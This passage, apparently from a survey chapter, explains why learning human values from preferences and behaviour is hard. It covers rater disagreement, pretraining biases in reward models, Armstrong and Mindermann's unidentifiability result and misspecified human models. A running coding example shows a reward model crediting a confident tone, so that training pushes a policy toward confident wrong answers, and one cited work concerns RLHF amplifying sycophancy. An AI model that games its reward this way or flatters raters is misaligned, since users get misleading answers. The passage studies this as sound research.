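Developers usually pool comparisons from many raters. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard methods treat those raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Unless someone reweights the data, a rater who labels 5,000 pairs has ten times the influence of one who labels 500.

The 73% in the coding example could come from at least two kinds of groups. Every rater might mildly prefer the confident answer and pick it 73% of the time, or 73% of raters might always pick the confident answer while the other 27% always pick the hesitant one. The network assigns one point to confidence in both cases, even though nobody in the second group has a mild preference. For that group, a developer might do better to let users choose the tone.

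Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. An even split, for instance, has three extreme explanations:

| What the raters are like | Same rater repeats their choice | Rater declines to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies from moment to moment | 50% of the time | Never |
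| Two equal camps with firm preferences | Always | Never |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone flips a coin | 50% of the time | Always |

Asking the same rater twice identifies firm disagreement, and an option to abstain identifies hidden ties. Both are needed to separate all three explanations. In the coding example, two raters chosen at random from either group would disagree about 39% of the time. But a rater asked twice would give different answers 39% of the time in the first group and never in the second. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting the repeats on a small subset of questions, which sounds affordable. But they tested the idea only on synthetic data, and real raters may remember their first answers.

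The same difficulty applies to types of rater. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal which types exist or how common each is, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. But Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each rater are enough under mild conditions, provided the data records which comparisons came from the same person. Knowing the types would still not settle the coding example, because a rater who always treats tone as a clue is just as consistent as one who simply likes confident answers.

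Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. Suppose 70% of raters have a one-point preference for answers full of diagrams, while the other 30% use screen readers and have a five-point preference for plain text. Diagrams win 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 51% of comparisons, so the reward model puts them slightly ahead. Yet if points are comparable between people, the average preference is 0.8 points in favour of plain text. The screen-reader users already choose plain text almost every time, so an even stronger preference would hardly change the result.

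*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that learning the average reward from anonymous comparisons is impossible in general. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) recovers the average preference by also recording how long raters take to choose. This method requires a further human model, in which people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold, and it assumes that everyone has the same threshold.

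### Values that no rater supplied

Some of a reward model's preferences do not come from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six are based on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma.

The researchers asked each reward model to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends". The researchers compared the words' ranks rather than raw scores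 because different models score on different scales.

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if it reflects something like a value. The differences were of medium size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring words overall, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

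A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the other differences may partly reflect something besides values.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each word as an answer. They found it both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text.

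They also used the policy formula in reverse. If training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r / λ), then the ratio between any two language models' probabilities implies a reward that would turn one model into the other. They weighted this ratio to ignore words that neither model would use. In the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,000 candidates and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

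This left open whether the developers' training had also mattered, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models. They used the Bradley–Terry loss, with the same comparisons and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then held steady. In runs using 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap shrank with more data and was largely gone at about 100,000. Reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and their gap with Llama remained at the largest amount of data.

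Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a large gap. But their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve that model's preferences.

For answers longer than a word, Christian and colleagues cite earlier searches that found similar patterns, but they infer the effect on trained policies from the top-scoring words. Their own training runs used models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and updated only a small set of added weights, so fuller training might remove more of the bias. Ordinary preference data also probably contains few comparisons about the greatest thing in the world, and the starting point probably matters most where raters have provided little evidence.

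In Bayesian terms, the pretrained network acts somewhat like a prior over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir had to write their prior down, and critics could dispute it. The network learns its prior from an enormous amount of text by people who weren't judging anyone's answers, and a developer adopts that prior by choosing a base model, usually for its performance.

The base model is also a third possible source of the point that the coding network adds for confidence, besides the raters' tastes and their mistakes. An auditor could test this by training reward models from several base models on the same comparisons. If the credit for confidence varied between them, the variation could not have come from the raters. If it didn't vary, the base models might still share the bias, since they learned from much of the same text.

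## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The coding network may have recorded a mistake as a value, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have revealed it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is general. Even a researcher who knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what the person wants without assuming something about how the person turns wants into actions.

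### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, where p contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. So behaviour by itself doesn't rule out a single reward function. Three of the pairs that fit are especially easy to construct. Here they are for the person in the corridor, who walks left:

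| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Every step left was perfect |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Every step left was the worst available |
| Ignores the reward and does what the person does | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |

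Each of these explanations predicts every step the person will ever take exactly as well as the truth does, though nobody would believe any of them. An assistant built on the top row would find nothing to improve, one built on the middle row would try to undo whatever the person did, and one built on the bottom row would have no reason to do anything.

IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes no decision, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others can be resolved by watching a perfect planner in enough different environments, but more environments may not help if the planner is imperfect. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that the resulting loss can be large. For any policy a machine follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half of the worst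 possible.

A system that only has to predict or imitate people doesn't need to separate their values from their mistakes, because it needs only the human policy π. The problem arises when the system is supposed to do better than the person. Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes it as separating the good part of human decisions from the bad part.

### Simplicity does not pick out the true pair

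Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference could separate a person's values from their mistakes. They measured the simplicity of each pair of reward function and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

Any pair that fits already contains the policy, since one short command (run the planner on the reward) will produce it. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. So none of those pairs can be much longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged and takes very little code. The person's true reward function and its exact opposite therefore come out about equally simple. (These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short.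 One could always design a language that abbreviates the true pair to a single symbol, but only by knowing the answer already.)

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a true account of a person has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what they will pay, and why it seems to sway them more for chocolate than for wine. This isn't fully convincing, because those facts are part of the person's behaviour, which every pair has to reproduce. If people do have wants and mental shortcuts, the shortest description of their behaviour might well mention both.

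A better argument is that the true pair also contains judgements that the behaviour lacks, such as that paying more because of an irrelevant number is a mistake but paying more for nicer chocolate is not. Even if the true pair were the simplest, its exact opposite would be only a few lines longer, so simplicity would favour the true pair by an uncomfortably small margin.

### Normative assumptions

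To separate values from mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are claims about a person's reward or planner that no amount of observation could establish. People must already rely on such assumptions, because the theorem applies to human observers too, yet they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives examples of normative assumptions: people are at least weakly rational; anchoring on an irrelevant number, in a particular case, is a bias; and people often fail to think of options they have never seen. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is another normative assumption. It excludes the perverse planner and the indifferent one, but it is still uncomfortably close to the top row of the table. The researcher Rohin Shah told Filan (2020) in an interview that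 when people make the same mistake every time, anyone using a Boltzmann model would have to conclude that they wanted to make it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. It relies on an assumption that someone has to supply, a numerical limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The method then rules out any reward function under which a demonstrator would have done worse than their limit.

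Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how many assumptions would be enough. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let an algorithm interpret everything people have written about psychology and learn the rest from that. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases share so many mechanisms in the brain that the examples don't generalise, and the algorithm misidentifies preferences in cases the labels don't cover. Today's language models make the optimistic scenario look more plausible than it did in 2020, since they can usually identify a textbook bias. But people have already labelled the textbook cases, so success on those doesn't show that the models can generalise to unlabelled ones.

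### The same gap in the coding example

It would be easy to dismiss all this as a puzzle about silly explanations. Unfortunately, the sensible ones have the same problem. In the coding example, correct code is worth two points to the rater. Suppose a confident tone raises the rater's belief that the code is correct by δ, and the rater also places a value w on the tone itself. When the test results are hidden, the confident answer's expected lead is 2δ + w. The 73% result puts that lead at one point, so

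2δ + w = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns, and many different raters satisfy it:

| δ | w | What the rater is like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Enjoys a confident tone and infers nothing from it |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Enjoys it somewhat and also treats it as a clue |
| 0.5 | 0 | Cares only about the code and treats tone as a clue |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | Dislikes the tone but treats it as a strong clue |

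With 1,000 comparisons, a researcher would know the sum 2δ + w to within about 0.14, and with 100,000 to within about 0.014. Neither dataset would help identify which row is right. In a Bayesian analysis, the data would narrow the posterior to a line, and the position along that line would depend entirely on the prior.

The reward model gives tone one point, which amounts to choosing the top row, although nobody decided that δ is 0. A system trained that way would sound confident even to the rater in the bottom row, who dislikes a confident tone. Finding δ takes a different kind of data, and a later section describes a suitable experiment.

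### What remains open when the human model is right

Even if the human model is exactly right, so that the planner is known, unlimited observation of behaviour would still leave the reward function partly undetermined. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a person who follows the Boltzmann rule, exactly two kinds of change to the reward function leave the policy the same.

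One way to change a reward function without changing the choices it predicts is to move reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, a commuter might choose between walking, which is worth 0, and taking a bus that is on time half the time. An on-time ride is worth 4 and a late one −2, so the bus is worth 1 on average. A reward function that swaps these two values also makes the bus worth 1 on average, so it predicts the same choices.

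The other kind, called potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can give each state any number and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 100 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. Entering the kitchen adds 90, and leaving on the next step subtracts 100, which is also 90 after discounting. The two cancel, so the shaping doesn't affect behaviour.

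Both ambiguities are harmless as long as the system uses the learned reward in the original environment, because every candidate reward ranks all possible policies in the same order. If the person is a perfect planner, behaviour reveals which policies are best but usually not how the others rank. The ambiguities can cause errors when the environment changes. If the bus becomes punctual 90% of the time, its true value to the commuter rises to 3.4, but under the swapped reward it falls to −1.4, and an assistant using that reward would recommend walking. If a robot plans with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, each brief visit to the kitchen earns a spurious 90 − 80 = 10 points.

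Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the discount factor or in the probabilities of outcomes can make the inferred reward as wrong as their measure allows. This worst case depends on bonuses of unlimited size, so a prior that favoured moderate rewards might prevent much of this error. Economists face a similar limit, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to a 2002 proof by Magnac and Thesmar that choices determine people's rewards only up to a potential of this kind.

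The reassuring half of this result doesn't apply to the coding example, because the model of the human is itself uncertain there. Different values of δ and w rank the same answers differently even when the environment stays the same.

### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the right planner when nobody knows it. Their network took in a map and a reward function and returned a policy, and they trained it to match the behaviour of simulated people.

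They couldn't avoid assumptions altogether. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That isn't enough, since someone who consistently pursues the opposite of their reward also meets this condition. So they added one of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used that planner to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.
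- **People are close to optimal.** The network first learned to imitate perfect planners. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of behaviour.

The tasks were 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were six kinds of simulated person: a perfect planner, a short-sighted one, two who discounted the future hyperbolically, one who was overconfident about where each move would lead and one who was underconfident. Each came in two versions, with and without random noise in their choices. The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward:

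| Treatment of the planner | People without noise | People with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed to follow the Boltzmann rule | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

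Learning beat the Boltzmann assumption by 7 to 10 points on average, but much of this gain came from not having to know in advance whether people were noisy. When people were not noisy, learning did no better than assuming they were perfect. When they were noisy, the version of learning that started from a perfect planner beat the Boltzmann assumption by only one point. Known rewards were more useful, but they are hard to obtain outside a simulation. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much as one.

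A neural network is also only an approximate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning, the score for people without noise rose to 95.8%. They concluded that the precision lost by using a neural network dwarfs the benefit of learning biases. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact calculation scored only 48.1% for noisy people and 71.9% overall, well below both learning methods.

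The network in the last row, which had neither extra assumption, inferred worthless rewards but was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that had started from a perfect planner. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the network with the worthless rewards.

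### Must the assumption be open to inspection?

Any system that has to improve on human behaviour must assume some model of the human. That alone doesn't show the model should be written down where people can inspect it, because the theorem applies to explicit models too. Armstrong and Mindermann's view of human judgment also counts against short, readable models. If telling biases from preferences is as complicated as they think, any model that fits on a page is probably wrong somewhere.

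Their poker example shows why the labels in a model need checking. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Reading the algorithm in her head could reveal which goal she has, but only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" actually represents that probability. An auditor who reads an explicit human model likewise has to check that its parameters represent what their labels describe.

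There is still a good argument for openness about assumptions that the usual data can't test. People have to judge these assumptions using other evidence and open argument, and they can only argue about an assumption they can find. This is a reason to disclose the assumptions and make them changeable, but not to require the whole system to be an explicit model. A developer could keep a black-box reward model and state that it treats δ as 0.

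### Asking, teaching and intervening

Asking people what they want does not by itself solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe because, as Armstrong points out, speech is behaviour too. A listener has to decide whether to take it literally, and nobody would take a dishonest politician literally. But some assumptions are much safer than others. It is far more modest to assume that raters usually tell the truth about how often they think confident answers are correct than to assume that they value whatever they click on. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, and the difference may reveal a bias.

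Stated opinions can be unreliable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who gave the same response a score of 1 on one occasion and 91 on another. The response only repeated the user's input, so the annotator probably hadn't read it properly on one of those occasions.

Teaching raters can also help. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people about what an AI agent could do changed both their beliefs and their preferences between its actions. This suggests that beliefs affect the comparisons people give, and that developers can influence those beliefs. The study did not train a full system on the improved comparisons.

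*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time will seem to work 70% of the time, and the user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option works 70% of the time. An observer who only watches can never tell the two people apart, but a system can also intervene and watch what happens.

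A user with confirmation bias dismisses failures more readily the more they trust an option. The observer can test for this by making a trusted option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will probably carry on. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures can distinguish the two with any desired reliability, provided the user starts out confident enough in the option. But the test can't detect a user whose only bias is to overlook some successes, because that user sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. The proof also assumes a particular rule for how users learn and choose, so even this intervention depends on a model of the human.

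## What a wrong human model does to the inferred values

No human model is exactly right, so it matters how fast the inferred values go wrong when the model does. In the coding example, this is easy to calculate. Suppose the rater cares only about working code, so the true value of a confident tone, w, is 0. A confident tone raises the rater's belief that the code works by δ = 0.5. The comparisons show only that 2δ + w = 1, so anyone who assumes a value for δ will infer that w is 1 − 2δ:

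| Assumed δ | Inferred value of a confident tone | Wrong answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Bradley–Terry model) | 1 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0 | 0.2% |

The last column covers the earlier policy that can add three units of confidence to a wrong answer. That answer starts with a 10% share against a plain correct answer, and λ is again 0.5. The inferred value is off by twice the error in δ, so a half-right assumption halves the error. The policy improves much more than the inferred value does, because three units of confidence at half a point each no longer outweigh two points for correct code.

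The Bradley–Terry model implicitly sets δ to 0, which is a poor default for this rater but correct for one who simply enjoys a confident tone. Assuming a δ of 0.25 for the second rater would undervalue the tone by half a point.

### How small errors can become large ones

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the human model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof covers any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but wants something very different. The squared error in the inferred reward is then more than half of the largest possible.

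In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter θ determines which numbers are good: low ones if θ is near 0 and high ones if it's near 1. This person's θ is near 0, but they overvalue a very narrow range of numbers next to 1, and are a billion times as likely to pick each of those as the model predicts. An observer who uses the model and sees a single pick from that range will infer that θ is near 1, which is about as wrong as possible. Yet if the range is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it less than once in a thousand tries, so their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions.

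Real people are unlikely to have a bias at precisely the actions that an observer happens to record. Hong and colleagues therefore proved a second, more hopeful theorem, which excludes people like this one. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, forms a single hill that curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will never switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Under this assumption, on average over possible datasets,

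squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's, and is zero when they match. It is averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c reflects how strongly behaviour depends on reward, so the guarantee is weak if people would act much the same whatever they wanted.

The coding example meets the condition, with c about 0.1, if the value of tone lies between 0 and 1. Assuming δ = 0 gives a KL divergence of 0.11, so the theorem limits the squared error to 2.1, and the actual error is 1. Assuming δ = 0.25 reduces the divergence to 0.026 and the limit to 0.5, and the actual squared error is 0.25.

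An auditor can't calculate these limits from the comparisons because the KL divergence in the theorem compares the person with the model at the person's true reward, which is unknown. Checking predictions doesn't help either, since all three values of δ fit the comparisons equally well.

The single-hill condition can also fail without any contrived bias. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best move if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If someone goes up, the parameter could be either low or high, and a slight change in the human model might move the best fit from one to the other. They warn that anyone who relies on the theorem when its condition fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

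### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases behave as the optimistic theorem predicts. In three grids, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The program inferred the value of the goal by assuming that the person was noisily optimal. But some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and took the dangerous route too readily. Others were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint too readily.

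In all three grids, reward errors were small when KL divergences were small, and they grew less than proportionally as the divergence rose. The size of the bias predicted the reward error less well. The same misjudgement of risk changed behaviour more in one grid than in the others, and the reward error was also larger in that grid.

The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. The results were similar for simulated players who misjudged the engine's power and for those still learning the game.

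Ten people played a simplified version, and the researchers trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers blended this imitation with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions and used each blend as the human model. The program located the pad more accurately when the blend contained more of the imitation, and small errors in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

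This is decent evidence that extreme sensitivity is unusual. But the program had only one number to infer, and each blend moved directly towards the behaviour of the imitated players. Researchers who improve a real human model usually add one bias at a time, which can make the inference worse. For example, if the confident answer always appears second and raters favour the first answer by one point, this would cancel the effect of their belief about tone, and the two answers would win equally often. A model with neither bias would correctly infer that raters place no value on tone, while a model that included only the belief about tone would infer a value of −1.

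### Errors the Boltzmann rule tolerates

Some errors in the human model do no harm at all, at least with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors these are for the standard models. They used two standards for the inferred reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true reward, and the looser one only requires it to agree on which policies are best. For a system that assumes the Boltzmann choice rule, the results are as follows:

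| How the person differs from the assumed model | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| They have a different β | The ranking of all policies |
| Their slips follow another pattern, but the best action is always the likeliest | The best policies |
| The best action is sometimes not the likeliest | No guarantee |
| They discount the future at a different rate | No guarantee |
| They have different beliefs about what their actions lead to | No guarantee |

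A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors at all.

A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so the ranking stays the same. This holds only if one β applies to everything the person does and data is unlimited. In the earlier example where one good answer was hard to judge, β varied between pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model ranked the wrong answer first. Real data is also always limited, and in the corridor, two steps left gave a probability of either 98% or 73% depending on β. In grid experiments with few demonstrations, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) got its best results by assuming a lower β than the true one, and overall a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate.

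In the coding example in the third row of the table, a rater who can't see the test results chooses a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 73% of the time.

In later, longer work, Skalse and Abate measured the size of the reward error rather than only checking whether the rankings matched. Besides the result about tiny changes in the discount factor, they proved that an arbitrarily small change in a person's behaviour can reverse the inferred reward.

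This seems to contradict the encouraging theorem of Hong and colleagues, but much of the conflict comes from how each team measures error. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee by only 0.01 points, so they choose tea 50.25% of the time. If the observed rate is half a percentage point too low, the inferred preference will flip to coffee. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the overall size of rewards, so this flip counts as the largest possible error. Under Hong and colleagues' measure, it is an error of 0.02 points. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof about small changes in behaviour needs rewards very close to zero, which are probably rare. An error of half a percentage point would rarely reverse a strong preference.

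### Biases that reveal values

Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's values than perfect behaviour. A perfect planner always takes the better of two options, whether it's better by one point or by five. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how strong their preference is.

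Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks the reward can be fully inferred from biased behaviour but not at all from perfect behaviour. In simulations with randomly generated tasks, every bias they tried except loss aversion was, at some strength, more informative than perfect planning, as long as the system knew the person's bias.

They found the same thing in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way regardless of their reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Observing the short-sighted drivers removed about half of the system's initial uncertainty about the reward, while observing the far-sighted ones removed 0.3%.

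A system benefits from a person's bias only if its human model includes that bias. When Chan and colleagues instead assumed a Boltzmann rule with β = 10, the system's estimate of the person's values worsened by much more than it varied between one known bias and another. The system could even end up with a worse estimate than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior.

One of their grids, with one reward near the person and another further away, shows why. A short-sighted person walks to the nearer reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to reach the other. The Boltzmann model has no term for short-sightedness, so the choice counts as evidence under that model that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

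In many cases, a human model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann rule. So did a model that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and a low discount factor. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result about discount factors, probably because the random tasks allowed only four values for each unknown reward, which excludes the extreme rewards that produce the worst case.

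All of these people were simulated because no one in the field can score an inference about a real person without knowing what that person truly values, and finding that out requires a human model.

### The wrong list of options

A robot can also go wrong by misjudging what else the person could have done. The earlier example was a shopper who bought expensive peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper packet. Freedman and colleagues simulated mistakes of this kind in grids with lava, where a person demonstrated the best route on their own list and the robot assumed a different list. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right list:

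| Difference between the person's list and the robot's | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| The lists partly overlap, and both contain the best route | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| The robot's list contains all of the person's routes, plus a better one | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| The lists partly overlap, and only the robot's contains the best route | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The typical mistake did no harm, since the median loss was zero for every kind of mistake. The high average in the last row comes from a few disastrous cases in which the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. In one case, the person could choose between only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse route that the person had rejected. The person therefore seemed to have chosen the route that was longest and had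 the most lava, and the robot concluded that the person liked both long trips and lava.

This can't happen in the second row, because the robot's list there contains everything the person rejected. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. A longer list still doesn't solve the peanut problem, which belongs in the second row. When the list is too short, though, the robot can tell that its model is wrong if the person does something that isn't on it, and can then fall back on a safe default.

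The mismatch can come from an ordinary misunderstanding. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it wrongly assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This one error lowered its score by 0.67 points.

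A robot can also misjudge whether a person is simply doing a task or choosing actions to teach it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work by Milli and Dragan showing that a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching always does worse than one that makes the opposite mistake. This resembles the advice to underestimate β slightly, because in both cases the safer error is to read less into each action.

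### Good predictions from wrong values

Developers usually check a model by testing its predictions. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified IRL, warn that this check can favour the wrong values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong scores 98%, so the check favours the first model. If a shortcut to the goal later appeared, the first model would wrongly predict that the person would carry on with the boring work.

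Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect a model with the right goal to also predict details, such as which boring tasks the person does first. But they point to a precedent in language modelling, where linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that ignored this structure predicted the next word better.

Their simulation of procrastination shows how confident inferences from a wrong model can become. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One model assumes that she plans optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. A second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring, because people who discount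 this way may keep putting off a task they care about. When Alice finally does the work, the first model treats her behavior over the whole period as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to its prior.

Better predictions in new situations would help with Alice, but they don't always show what someone values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many hypothetical situations. Most people would still say an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes. They rely on what they know about addiction, which standard IRL can't learn from Bob's choices, for the same reason that absurd pairs of planner and reward can fit any behaviour.

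### Do learned reward models escape?

Learned reward models avoid some of these errors. When a rater compares two finished answers, the developer knows which options the rater considered, unless the rater read only one. The Bradley–Terry formula also has no planner or discount factor for the developer to get wrong. This advantage probably shrinks when raters compare long pieces of work by AI agents, because they must judge what each step will lead to, often after seeing only part of the work.

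Black-box reward models are still subject to errors about the rater's beliefs. In the coding example, the Bradley–Terry model makes the largest error in the first table, and a more capable network would only reproduce that error more precisely.

Small departures from the formula can also have large effects. Suppose answers A and C each beat a poor answer B 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that A and C are evenly matched. If A instead beat B 99.95% of the time, the model would predict that A beats C 95% of the time. Stray clicks by raters, which the formula doesn't allow for, could easily hide a difference that small. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that this problem affects a broad class of preference models. It also describes a trade-off in which developers can represent very strong preferences faithfully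 or keep predictions stable, but not both.

The fitted scores can reverse the direction of people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs win rates for four answers that no set of scores can fit exactly. The log-odds of the raters' choices, averaged over the policy's usual answers, favour the first two answers over the other two, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores favour the other two. The win rates are invented, so the example shows that a reversal is possible but not how often it happens.

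Training the policy then amplifies any errors in the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which training makes acceptable answers rarer, even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

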